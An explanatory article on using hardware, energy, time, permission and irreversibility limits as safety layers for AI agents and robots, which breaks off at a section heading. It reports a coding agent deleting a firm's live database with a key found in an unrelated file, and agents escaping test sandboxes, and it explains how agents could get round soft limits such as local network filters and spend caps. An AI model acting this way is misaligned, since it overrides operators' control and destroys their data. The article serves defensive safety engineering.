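# Physical and operational limits as a safety layer for AI: computing power, energy, time, outside permission and irreversible actions

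## What is a hard limit, and how does it differ from a rule?

Physical and operational limits restrict an AI system from outside its software. They set how much computing power and electricity the system gets, how fast its actions take effect, whose permission it needs, and whether anyone can undo what it has done. They matter most for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, accounts or machines rather than only answering questions. Engineers have put such limits on dangerous machinery for well over a century. Their use on AI is recent, and much of it is still only proposed.

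A company might let an AI agent manage and delete its files but want its accounting records left alone. It can write "do not delete anything in this folder" into the instructions the agent reads before each task, or it can keep the records in storage that rejects every deletion for 30 days after a file arrives. Amazon Web Services sells such storage. In the strictest setting, compliance mode, no user can delete or overwrite a locked file or shorten the lock, not even the root user, the login with full powers over the account.

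An instruction not to delete files and a storage service that rejects delete commands both work if the agent understands its task and follows its instructions. If the agent misreads the task or somebody tricks it, the instruction may fail because it relies on the agent to follow it. The storage service rejects the delete command regardless of why the agent sent it.

The instruction is a software rule, meaning a restriction that depends on the model's training, its instructions, or a program in the same software environment as the agent. The storage lock is a hard limit, a restriction that the agent cannot lift with anything it can read, write or run. The place where a restriction takes effect is its enforcement point. The lock's enforcement point is Amazon's storage servers. The agent can send requests to these servers but cannot change their programs.

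How hard a limit is depends on what someone would have to change to lift it, and on whether the agent can reach that thing. The agent can get past the instruction without anyone changing anything, just by acting against it. To get past the lock, someone would have to break into Amazon's systems or, according to the training notes in KodeKloud's *Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3)*, delete the entire AWS account. An agent that holds the login for closing accounts could therefore get past even this lock. AWS also offers a milder governance mode, in which users with a special permission can delete a file early, so how hard that limit is depends on who holds the permission.

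The same points mattered in a real deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how the firm's coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test copy of the firm's software. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the firm's data, using a digital key it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live customer database and its backups.

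Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that the firm had configured explicit safety rules. One of them, as quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Read literally, that rule did not cover this case, because a web request to a hosting company is not a git command. The agent wrote afterwards that it had broken its rules, but that statement is just more text from the same model and is weak evidence of what happened inside it.

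Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, a 48-hour delay during which a customer could cancel a deletion. According to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the delay applied to deletions made on the dashboard, the web page customers use, but not to the same deletions made through the API, the channel programs use. The agent used the API. Railway then extended the delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). Railway says it recovered all the data, though TechRepublic reported a restoration from a three-month-old backup.

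### Five grades of hardness

Hardness comes in degrees. The test gives this order, from hardest to softest:

| Grade | Example | What someone would have to change | Can the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of nature | A message to a server 3,000 km away and back takes at least 20 milliseconds | Nothing anyone could change | No |
| Fixed by construction | A computer with no network hardware | The machine itself, by fitting a part | Only through a person or a robot |
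| Separate device | A circuit breaker | The breaker's switch or wiring | Not unless the breaker takes commands over a network |
| Separate software | A storage lock on another company's servers | A setting, a permission or a program on those servers | Only with the right login, or by breaking in |
| Same software as the agent | An instruction, or a checking program on the agent's own computer | A file, a setting, or nothing at all | Usually yes |

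The 20 milliseconds are the 6,000 km round trip divided by the speed of light, 300,000 km per second. No agent can raise that speed, but one that can rent a nearer server can shorten the distance and so reduce the delay.

Limits at the soft end are vulnerable because agents need wide powers to be useful. Current agents can run commands, start processes and modify files on the computer that hosts them. The programs meant to restrain them often run on that computer too, so an agent may be able to edit the configuration of its own restraints. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two co-authors at Princeton University, 2026) proposes moving enforcement "below any layer that AI can reach", into the circuits of the chip. The design assumes that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the chip, and it requires equal protection for the signal that triggers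 the limit. Limits outside the chip need the same protection for their signals, because a circuit breaker controlled by an ordinary office computer is no harder to get past than that computer.

### Two limits that are softer than they look

A cloud spending cap appears to be a hard limit. With the cap Google introduced as a public preview in July 2026, the customer sets a monthly amount for one service in one project, and Google pauses new use of the service when the estimated cost passes that amount. For AI services, the cap triggers within minutes of the threshold, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026).

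Google Cloud's manual *Manage spend cap budgets* lists the gaps in the cap. Enforcement lags behind spending, and the customer pays for the excess. Requests already under way run to completion. Rented machines and storage keep running and costing money, so the cap may have no effect on an agent that runs on such a machine. At the start of the next month, the cap lifts automatically and the count resets to zero. Before then, anyone with the right permission can lift it by hand, after which it will not trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount. Moving the project to another billing account also lifts the cap.

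The lag alone can be expensive. If an agent spends $600 an hour and the cap takes ten minutes to act, the overrun is $100. AWS's budget tool typically updates its figures 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, so the same agent could spend $4,800 to $7,200 before the figures changed. Google's cap is useful protection against a surprising bill, but it is separate software with a known expiry date, and it hardly limits an agent whose own login has permission to lift caps.

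Network filters have similar weaknesses. A company may use one to restrict its agent to approved websites. If the filter is a program on the agent's own computer and the agent has administrator rights there, the agent can switch it off. A filter on a separate router is harder to remove, but the agent may be able to bypass it. Some filters work by refusing to look up the addresses of forbidden sites, so a program that already has the numerical address can connect unless another rule blocks it. An approved site may also pass messages on to unapproved sites.

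### What the limits act on

Operators can limit five things. The first is computing. They can cap the total amount of calculation, or slow a running chip by withholding part of its resources, which engineers call throttling. The second is energy. Chips need electricity to calculate, so whoever controls the supply can limit computing by rationing power or cutting it off. The third is time. Time limits include rate limits, which cap how many actions or how much data may pass in a given period, and waiting periods, which delay an order's effect by a fixed time so that someone can cancel it.

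Outside permission means the agent needs an approval or an answer from a source it cannot imitate. A chip can also need permission, in the form of a signed, expiring licence without which it stops or slows down. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects or make up for them afterwards. Operators can block such actions, or change the surroundings so that fewer actions are irreversible, for example by keeping backups so that deleted data can be restored.

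A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word. Training produces the model by running it over very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is the use of the finished model, and an agent needs it for every token it writes. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. Compute is the total amount of calculation, counted in FLOP or in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Most of this calculation runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI and usually descended from graphics processors (GPUs).

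A cap on training compute restricts which models anyone can make, while a cap on inference compute restricts how much an existing model can do in a day.

### Circuit breakers, interlocks and the Therac-25

The circuit breaker is a familiar precedent. In a common household type, too much current either heats a metal strip until it bends or energises an electromagnet. Either one releases a spring that opens the contacts, without any software. An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. For example, the door switches of a microwave oven cut the power when the door opens. Engineers try to make such devices fail closed, so that a broken wire or a lost signal blocks the action.

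*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how older safety engineering relied on redundancy, physical containment and procedural barriers. Engineers developed those methods for machines whose behaviour they could specify in advance. An AI system's behaviour changes with its prompts and updates, which makes the case of an older machine with unpredictable software even more relevant.

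That machine was the Therac-25, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built to treat cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from lawsuits and regulators' files. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. Its hardware could work without the computer, which was added for convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and decided not to include all of the Therac-20's hardware safeguards. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses.

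In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She corrected the entry within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets, but a software flaw made it miss corrections during most of that time. This left part of the machine set for X-rays and part for electrons. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second. The radiation sensors were overwhelmed and showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The man died five months later. In April the same fault fatally injured a second patient at the centre.

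The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were practising on it, then went months without tripping. After the Tyler accidents, the university's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the trips to this error and the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The Therac-20's independent protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance to its users. The same error killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked that independent hardware.

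Repairing that error would not have made the Therac-25 safe, because a different one caused the January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington. A counter in the program rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and a value of zero made the software skip a check on the machine's position. The operator happened to press a button at that moment. Because software both set up the beam and checked the setup, one programming error could defeat both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion.

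Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a single cause. They also fault AECL's testing, its follow-up of complaints and its repeated assurances to hospitals that an overdose was impossible. A later account, *Medical Devices*, adds that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. The Therac software also differed from AI agents in that it made mistakes but had no goal that the interlocks obstructed, so nothing was looking for a way around the Chicago breakers.

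The 1987 corrective plan added hardware again. A new circuit would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing, and a sensor would show the operator the position of the turntable that places equipment in the beam. Operators also got a foot switch that they had to hold down while certain parts moved. Wider practice changed less, and Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

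## Why add physical limits to software rules?

The Therac-20's breakers stopped an error that nobody had foreseen. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a short conference paper about work in progress, argues on theoretical grounds that even the best rules will fall short for AI. A sceptic could blame AECL's bad software and say that better rules would make separate hardware unnecessary, but that would not hold for AI if the paper is right.

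Young argues that an AI cannot, in general, check that it has understood its rules correctly, because the check takes too much computing. Even a perfect check would not be enough, Young argues, because no set of rules captures everything that people mean by a word like "harm". Young concludes that engineers should also limit what a machine can physically do, so that a misread or incomplete rule causes only limited damage. The advice is good, but the two theoretical claims prove less than Young thinks, and the practical reasons for following it are stronger.

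### Checking one's own reading of a rule

Rules in ordinary language contain words with more than one meaning. Young's *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) illustrates this with an AI that has three principles: be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" can mean giving users what they ask for or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" can mean not sharing data with outsiders or not recording conversations at all. Together, the principles have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible readings.

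Some of these meanings are incompatible. Young assumes that an AI needs the conversation history to give users what they ask for, so it cannot do this and also refrain from recording. An AI that actively corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests, because a correction may go against what the user asked for. Five of the eight readings satisfy both constraints: all four in which "helpful" means serving users' best interests, and one of the four in which it means giving them what they ask for.

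Young calls the general problem semantic self-verification. The task is to determine whether a set of ambiguous terms, each with two meanings, has a reading that satisfies every constraint on which meanings can go together. The number of readings doubles with each added term. A computer testing a billion readings per second would get through all the readings of 30 terms in about a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for 100 terms.

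Young proves that the problem is NP-complete, so even a method that avoids trying every reading is very unlikely to be fast in every case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years of trying, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

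The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about formulas made of true-or-false variables. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", and at least one must hold. Solving 3-SAT means determining whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term, its two values into the term's two meanings, and each clause into a constraint. Young then adds a self-referential statement to the effect that some reading of its own terms satisfies all the constraints. This statement is true exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to check such statements would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

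The translation is almost word for word, which makes the proof easy to follow and hard to dispute. But it applies less to real AI systems than it seems to, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle chip-design formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables by exploiting their structure. Young's own example is an easy type, because each constraint links only two terms, and engineers have had a fast method for any number of two-term constraints since the 1970s. The result also describes how difficulty grows as rulebooks get longer, so it does not show that any particular rulebook is too hard to check.

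Checking a given reading is quick even in the hard cases, because the AI only has to test it against each constraint once. Young's proof uses this fact to show that the problem belongs to NP. The hard part is finding a consistent reading or showing that there is none. A consistent reading may also be the wrong one. Five readings pass in the example, but the person who wrote the principles presumably had one in mind. The AI would have to ask which one, because the constraints do not contain that information and more computing will not supply it.

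Young also proposes a rule of thumb that if a system answers a complicated question about its rules within seconds, it cannot have made a complete check. No fast method is likely to be complete for every possible question, but a single fast answer is weak evidence that the check was incomplete, because that question may have been easy.

The worst case matters when an attacker chooses the questions. Young suggests that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, could be the hard cases that approximate methods handle badly. No evidence supports this hypothesis so far. Many jailbreaks use simple tricks such as role play, and nothing suggests that they work because a long chain of constraints was too hard to compute.

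### What a specification leaves out

The next step of the argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose an AI's action is picked at random and people judge whether it was harmful. Young calls the true verdict O. The entropy H(O) is the average uncertainty about the verdict before anyone knows it. If half of all actions are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If every action is harmless, H(O) is 0. In general, H(O) is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible verdicts, where p is the probability of each verdict.

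Young calls the specification I. A written rule does not vary from case to case, so it makes most sense to read I as the verdict that the rule gives on the same action. The conditional entropy H(O|I) is the uncertainty about the true verdict that remains once the rule's verdict is known. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information, which measures how much one verdict reveals about the other. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the standard definition, which in Young's notation reads:

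I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I)

The I before the brackets stands for mutual information, and the I inside them stands for the specification. If half of all actions are harmful and the rule agrees with people on 90% of harmful actions and 90% of harmless ones, the remaining uncertainty H(O|I) is about 0.47 bits. The rule therefore provides about 0.53 bits of the 1 bit needed to settle every case.

Young claims that I(O;I) is strictly less than H(O) whenever H(O) is above zero, however good the learning method and however much data it has. The claim relies on the premise that people decide what counts as harm, so O lies outside the specification. It also relies on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If developers derive a rule from examples of people's judgements, the rule cannot contain more information about harm than the examples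 did.

The theorem shows that the rule contains no more information than the examples, but not that it contains less than the whole concept. By the definition above, H(O) and I(O;I) differ by H(O|I), so the strict inequality holds only if H(O|I) is above zero, and it is not enough for H(O) to be above zero.

For example, let O be whether a lorry weighs more than 40 tonnes. No rulebook contains that fact, and it is uncertain until someone weighs the lorry. An accurate weighbridge removes all of that uncertainty, so H(O|I) is zero and I(O;I) equals H(O).

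Young's inequality therefore implies that a rule that leaves some cases open misses some information. The theorem cannot establish whether rules about harm leave cases open, but they very probably do. The same dose of a drug can help one patient and injure another, and no finite text lists every circumstance that matters. People also disagree about what harm is. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) calls philosophers' attempts to explain harm "a mess", and counts over 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposed AI Act. Young's *What is Harm?* (2025) claims that complete specification is impossible for any system where harm is defined outside the specification. The weighbridge is a counterexample to this general claim, because a specification can fully capture a fact that lies outside it.

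Young also proposes a measure of alignment quality, the Safety-Capability Ratio, I(O;I) divided by H(O). The rule in the example above scores 0.53. The measure has a serious defect, because a rule that labelled every harmful action harmless and vice versa would score a perfect 1, since reversing its verdicts would give the true ones. The ratio also doesn't account for how bad each error is, so overlooking a bruise can lower the score as much as overlooking a death.

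An incomplete rule can still be safe if it is good enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines how much information this takes for an AI that maximises a reward function, which scores every outcome. The main theorem sets a minimum amount of information that a safe reward function must share with the true one, and the paper describes conditions under which this requirement becomes prohibitive.

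The theorem assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how bad one outcome is doesn't help predict how bad another is. Real values are often related. Someone who minds losing a hand will also mind losing a foot, and such patterns reduce how much a designer has to write down.

The minimum also depends on attainability, the highest probability with which a well-informed agent could bring about a given outcome. Physical limits reduce attainability. Young also asks, but doesn't answer, whether a physical limit, such as one on an agent's force, would leave the software with fewer ambiguous cases to interpret.

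### Bounding what a machine can do

Young proposes to address both problems by limiting a machine's speed, force and reach in ways that hold whatever its software does. Young compares these limits to a circuit breaker, which cannot be "convinced" or "tricked". The proposal is so far a conceptual framework, with no device or test.

A physical limit is also a specification, but a coarser one than a written rule. Someone who limits a robot arm to 0.25 metres per second is using speed as a proxy for harm. That limit carries less information about harm than a long rulebook would, because many fast movements are harmless and some slow ones are not. If incompleteness were a decisive objection to written rules, it would be an even stronger objection to speed limits.

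A speed limit is also simple to check, because the checker only has to measure the speed and compare two numbers, with no ambiguous words to interpret. A separate device can do this, so an agent's misunderstanding of its task does not carry over to the device. Both advantages would remain even if semantic self-verification were easy and written rules were complete. The case for physical limits therefore rests on simple checks and independent equipment, as it did for the Therac-20, and does not need an impossibility theorem.

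Some digital limits share these advantages. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* describes a gate between a language model and the functions it can call on a computer. The gate passes a request only if the requested capability is on a declared list. The data processing inequality helps the designers here, because later processing cannot recover information that the gate has removed. If the gate allows only 16 possible messages, each message can carry at most 4 bits, since 2⁴ = 16. A thousand messages could then leak at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, which is about a paragraph of text.

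All such limits also depend on someone setting them up correctly. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories got out of test environments their operators believed were isolated, often because somebody had misconfigured the isolation. These cases are evidence against relying on software rules alone, and also against relying on a limit that exists only as a setting, because a wrong setting can go unnoticed until something gets through. Removing a machine's network hardware leaves fewer settings to get wrong, but it also rules out any task that needs a network.

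### Does a finite budget bound the harm?

The gate with 16 permitted messages limits how much an agent can leak but not how much it can destroy. If one of the messages is an order to delete a database, 4 bits are enough to send it. A theorem from an online AI safety forum has the same problem. It claims that an agent with finite resources can do only finite harm, bounded by the size of its resources.

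The proof starts from the fact that every harmful action uses up some resources, such as computing or time. If the actions cost r₁, r₂ and so on, the costs add up to at most the total budget R. The proof then assumes that the harm from each action is at most f(r), where f is some function that increases with the resources spent. Adding up the actions gives:

total harm ≤ f(r₁) + f(r₂) + … ≤ f(r₁ + r₂ + …) ≤ f(R)

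The bound depends on the assumption about f, which is false for many of the actions that matter most. The deletion at PocketOS took a single web request, while an agent could use thousands of times more computing power to write a harmless report. If f is large enough to cover that deletion, the bound is too high to be useful.

The middle step fails too, even if harm does grow with resources. Suppose that f is the square root. Two actions that use 1 unit of resources each can then do 2 units of harm in total, but f(2) is only about 1.41. The proof would need the stronger assumption that splitting a budget into many small actions never allows more harm than using it all on one. But an agent could often do the most damage through small actions that use few resources. Even if every step held, the proof would limit harm to f(R), not to the budget R as the theorem states.

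A weaker version of the theorem does hold. If each harmful action uses at least c units of a resource and does at most D units of damage, an agent with a budget of R units can do at most (R ÷ c) × D units of damage. If a deletion order takes 100 tokens, an agent with 100,000 tokens could send up to 1,000 of them. Halving its budget still leaves 500, and one could be enough to delete a firm's only database. Lowering D through permissions and backups would help far more. Budgets work better against harm that builds up through repetition, such as spam or wasteful spending, because halving the budget roughly halves the harm.

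An agent does not have to supply the energy for the damage it causes. This weakens a related idea, that people are fairly safe because a human body can turn only so much energy into action so quickly, and that an AI would be safe under similar limits. In Tyler, for example, the operator of the Therac-25 started the beam with a keystroke, which takes a few thousandths of a joule at most, and the machine's power supply provided the beam's energy. A command to a dam, a power station or a bank account likewise only triggers something that the agent does not power.

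### Robots that may touch people

When a machine can hurt someone only by hitting or squeezing them, the harm depends on the machine's own movement. Industrial robots nearly fit this description, and engineers have worked out detailed limits for them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published these limits in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four ways for robots and people to work together, two of which limit the robot while it moves on its own.

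Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before a person can reach it. A common method is a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers the stop when someone crosses it. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) use 1.6 metres per second as an example of the highest speed for any part of the human body. If the robot needs half a second to detect a person and stop, a person moving at that speed can cover 0.8 metres. The safety distance has to include those 0.8 metres, the distance the robot travels while stopping, and a margin for measurement errors.

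Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask how a stationary robot could remain safe if somebody ran into it. Their method depends on the person's assumed speed.

Power and force limiting allows contact between a robot and a person, but limits the robot's speed so that a collision stays below the force at which pain begins. According to Zanella and colleagues, the pain thresholds come partly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Pain usually begins before injury, so the limits leave some margin.

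The speed limit follows from a simple model of a collision. A robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a stationary body part with effective mass m_H. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the impact, which may differ from the mass of the part that makes contact. The skin and flesh between them act as a spring with stiffness k.

The spring is most compressed when robot and body part move at the same speed. Momentum does not change in the collision, so that common speed is m_R v ÷ (m_R + m_H). The two together then have less kinetic energy than the robot had before, and the difference is stored in the spring:

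energy in the spring = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two expressions equal, with F as the highest permitted force, gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

A heavier robot or stiffer tissue therefore requires a lower speed. The equation holds whether or not the robot bounces off, because the force peaks before any rebound. But it assumes that nothing else pushes on the robot during the impact, so a motor that keeps pushing after contact needs its own force limit.

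Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values, which for the face are a force of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. Zanella and colleagues use the Franka Emika Panda, a lightweight arm, as their example robot. Its effective mass is 5.545 kg under the specification's rule, which adds half the mass of the moving parts to the mass of any load.

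The reduced mass is 5.545 × 4.4 ÷ 9.945 = 2.45 kg. The speed limit is 65 ÷ √(2.45 × 75,000), or about 0.15 metres per second. At that speed, the face compresses by just under a millimetre and absorbs about 0.03 joules. If a wall keeps the person's head from moving back, the robot's full mass replaces the reduced mass in the formula, and the limit falls to about 0.10 metres per second.

The same calculation gives very different speeds for other parts of the body:

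| Body part | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit if free to move back (m/s) | Speed limit if trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Lower arm | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Hand | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.22 |

The speeds for a chest, arm or hand that can move back are based on twice the listed force, because the specification allows at least double for contacts shorter than half a second. It doesn't allow this for the face. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a limit of 280 newtons in the first half-second and 140 after that. A hand is light and normally moves out of the way, so trapping it against a table cuts the permitted speed to about a sixth.

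### How well the robot limits hold up

A simple limit can still be set at the wrong value. Thumm and colleagues point out that the standard also offers a reduced-speed mode, which treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but they say heavy robots exceed the force thresholds at that speed. Using the equation, a robot with an effective mass of 100 kg that traps a hand at 0.25 metres per second produces a force of 0.25 × √(100 × 75,000), or about 685 newtons. The limits for a hand are 280 and 140 newtons.

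Sharp edges cause another problem, because the same force on a smaller area does more damage. Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory tests on tissue in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged parts when the body could not move back. Zanella and colleagues note that the same energy causes sharp pain when it comes from a needle and little or none when it comes from a foam ball. So energy alone does not determine harm even in a plain collision, where the energy view of safety works best.

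Safety limits also slow robots down. A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might hit has to stay at about 0.10 metres per second everywhere, in case it traps someone's face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the same robot could move more than ten times faster if it could detect that it would only touch less sensitive parts, such as an arm or the torso, and that the person was free to move back. This requires cameras or other sensors, and software to interpret what they record. The robot could then do more useful work, but its safety would depend partly on interpretation that a fixed limit avoids. If the software mistook a face for a shoulder, it would allow too high a speed.

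Thumm and colleagues built and tested SARA shield, a program that checks the movements an autonomous controller proposes for a robot. In every control cycle, the program calculates a short stretch of the proposed movement followed by an emergency stop, then works out every position a nearby person could reach in that time. If contact is possible, it checks that the robot would be moving slowly enough for that type of contact. The robot carries out the movement only if the whole sequence passes. Otherwise, it performs the last emergency stop that passed.

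The check does not depend on why the controller proposed the movement, so it also works with controllers trained by machine learning. In the team's experiments, the robot worked faster than with earlier methods and its contact energy stayed below the injury thresholds. The guarantee depends on knowing where the person is, to within a known error and delay. The experiments tracked the person with a motion-tracking system, which many factories do not have.

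Another method gives the robot an energy budget. Zanella and colleagues describe "virtual energy tanks", which are programs that track how much energy the controller puts into the robot. When the tank is empty, the controller cannot add more. This is the kind of resource limit sought in the forum theorem, and it works better here because engineers know how impact energy relates to force on the body. But a tank that starts with too much energy restricts nothing, and a robot can release a permitted amount of energy so suddenly that it hurts someone. Designers therefore also limit power, the rate at which energy flows.

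Many of these limits are values or programs in the robot's controller, which makes them easier to override than a circuit breaker. Young proposes surveying existing robots to record which of their safety limits can be physically verified and which depend only on software. This would be useful because two robots with the same stated speed limit may differ greatly in how easily an agent could remove it.

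According to Zanella and colleagues, Part 2 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main robot safety standard, includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged in an annex. The new edition also uses the term "collaborative" only for applications, meaning a particular robot with its tool and task, and no longer for robots themselves. This is because even a gentle robot arm is unsafe to touch if it is holding a knife.

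Other changes concern the equipment that enforces the limits. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American standards body ANSI, lists new cybersecurity requirements and two classes of robot. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, Class 1 covers very weak robots, whose control systems face reduced requirements, and most robots fall into Class 2. *Warning! Explicit Content*, in the trade magazine Machine Design, reports that the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. For robots under AI control, the cybersecurity requirements may matter most, because they protect the settings the limits depend on.

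### What a gentle robot can still do

Suppose a robot hands medicine to patients in a hospital. Its arm moves at 0.10 metres per second, slow enough to be safe even if it traps someone's face, and it stops at the lightest touch. If it hands over the wrong medicine, the patient may die even though the robot exceeded no contact limit, because those limits don't depend on which tablets are in the cup.

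The standard is not meant to cover this case. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes medical uses, healthcare, service robots open to the public, and consumer products. Even in a factory, it excludes hazards from processing materials, including pharmaceuticals. Its contact limits protect people near a robot from being hit or crushed, and other rules must cover what the robot makes or delivers.

To prevent the mistake, the hospital would have to compare the medicine with the patient's prescription before the robot lets go of the cup. A separate scanner could do this and keep the gripper closed if the two do not match. The closed gripper would be a physical limit, but opening it only for the right medicine would still depend on somebody writing the prescription correctly and a program reading it correctly.

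## How much does a cap on computing restrict what an AI can do?

A cap on computing limits how much an AI system calculates, whatever the calculation is for, so it applies equally whether the system is choosing the right medicine or the wrong one. But it covers every AI system, including those that don't control a robot arm, because producing each token takes arithmetic.

People use "a cap on computing" to mean three things. A training cap limits the computation used to train a model, a hardware cap limits the chips a finished model runs on, and a task budget limits the tokens, steps, money or hours an agent may use on one job.

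| Cap | Example | Who enforces it | Grade of hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Legal duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | A regulator, relying largely on the developer's own count | None, because nothing stops the run |
| Hardware | One server with eight chips and no network | The server's owner | Fixed by construction |
| Hardware | A quota of rented chips | The cloud company | Separate software |
| Task | 2.5 million tokens per job | A program that runs the agent | Same software as the agent, unless the program runs elsewhere |
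| Task | A spending limit on an account | The company that supplies the model | Separate software |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways that hardware could help enforce a cap on training computation. Chips would measure and report how much computation a training run uses, and encrypted connections would limit how many accelerators can work together. These ideas came from a workshop in August 2024, and the paper lists open problems with each.

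Operators can already set a budget for an agent's task. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight toolkits for building agents and found that all eight can limit the number of steps and the running time. An operator can also tell the agent how much of its budget remains, but models often exceed a tight budget that is stated only in the prompt. A firmer method is to run a monitor outside the agent that updates the total used after every action and halts the agent when the budget runs out.

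### From chips to tasks

A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model does about 2 FLOP per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If a chip delivers 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, its speed limit is:

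3 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10¹¹ = 3,000 tokens per second

Generating text is usually much slower, because the model writes one token at a time and the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory for each one. At one byte per parameter, the active parameters take up 50 gigabytes. A chip that reads 2 terabytes per second needs 25 milliseconds to fetch them, which allows 40 tokens per second in a single conversation. Ma and Forzani found in simulations that memory speed limits how fast a chip generates text when it serves few requests at once.

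When a chip runs many conversations at once, one pass through memory can produce a token for each of them. This raises total output towards 3,000 tokens per second, although no single conversation gets faster. The chip also reads a prompt faster than it writes, because it can process many of the prompt's tokens together. An operator can lower all these speeds by slowing the chip or limiting its electricity.

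In one day, the chip could process at most about 260 million tokens. A single conversation running at 40 tokens per second would produce about 3.5 million in that time.

The number of tasks the chip can do in a day depends on how long they are. *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. If an hour-long task takes 5 million tokens, the chip could do about 50 a day at its upper limit, but less than one at 40 tokens per second. The real number lies in between, because an agent's token count includes earlier text that the agent rereads at each step.

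These token figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. AISI also reports that the number of tokens needed grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. An hour-long task would then need about 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many.

### The FrontierMath Erdős test

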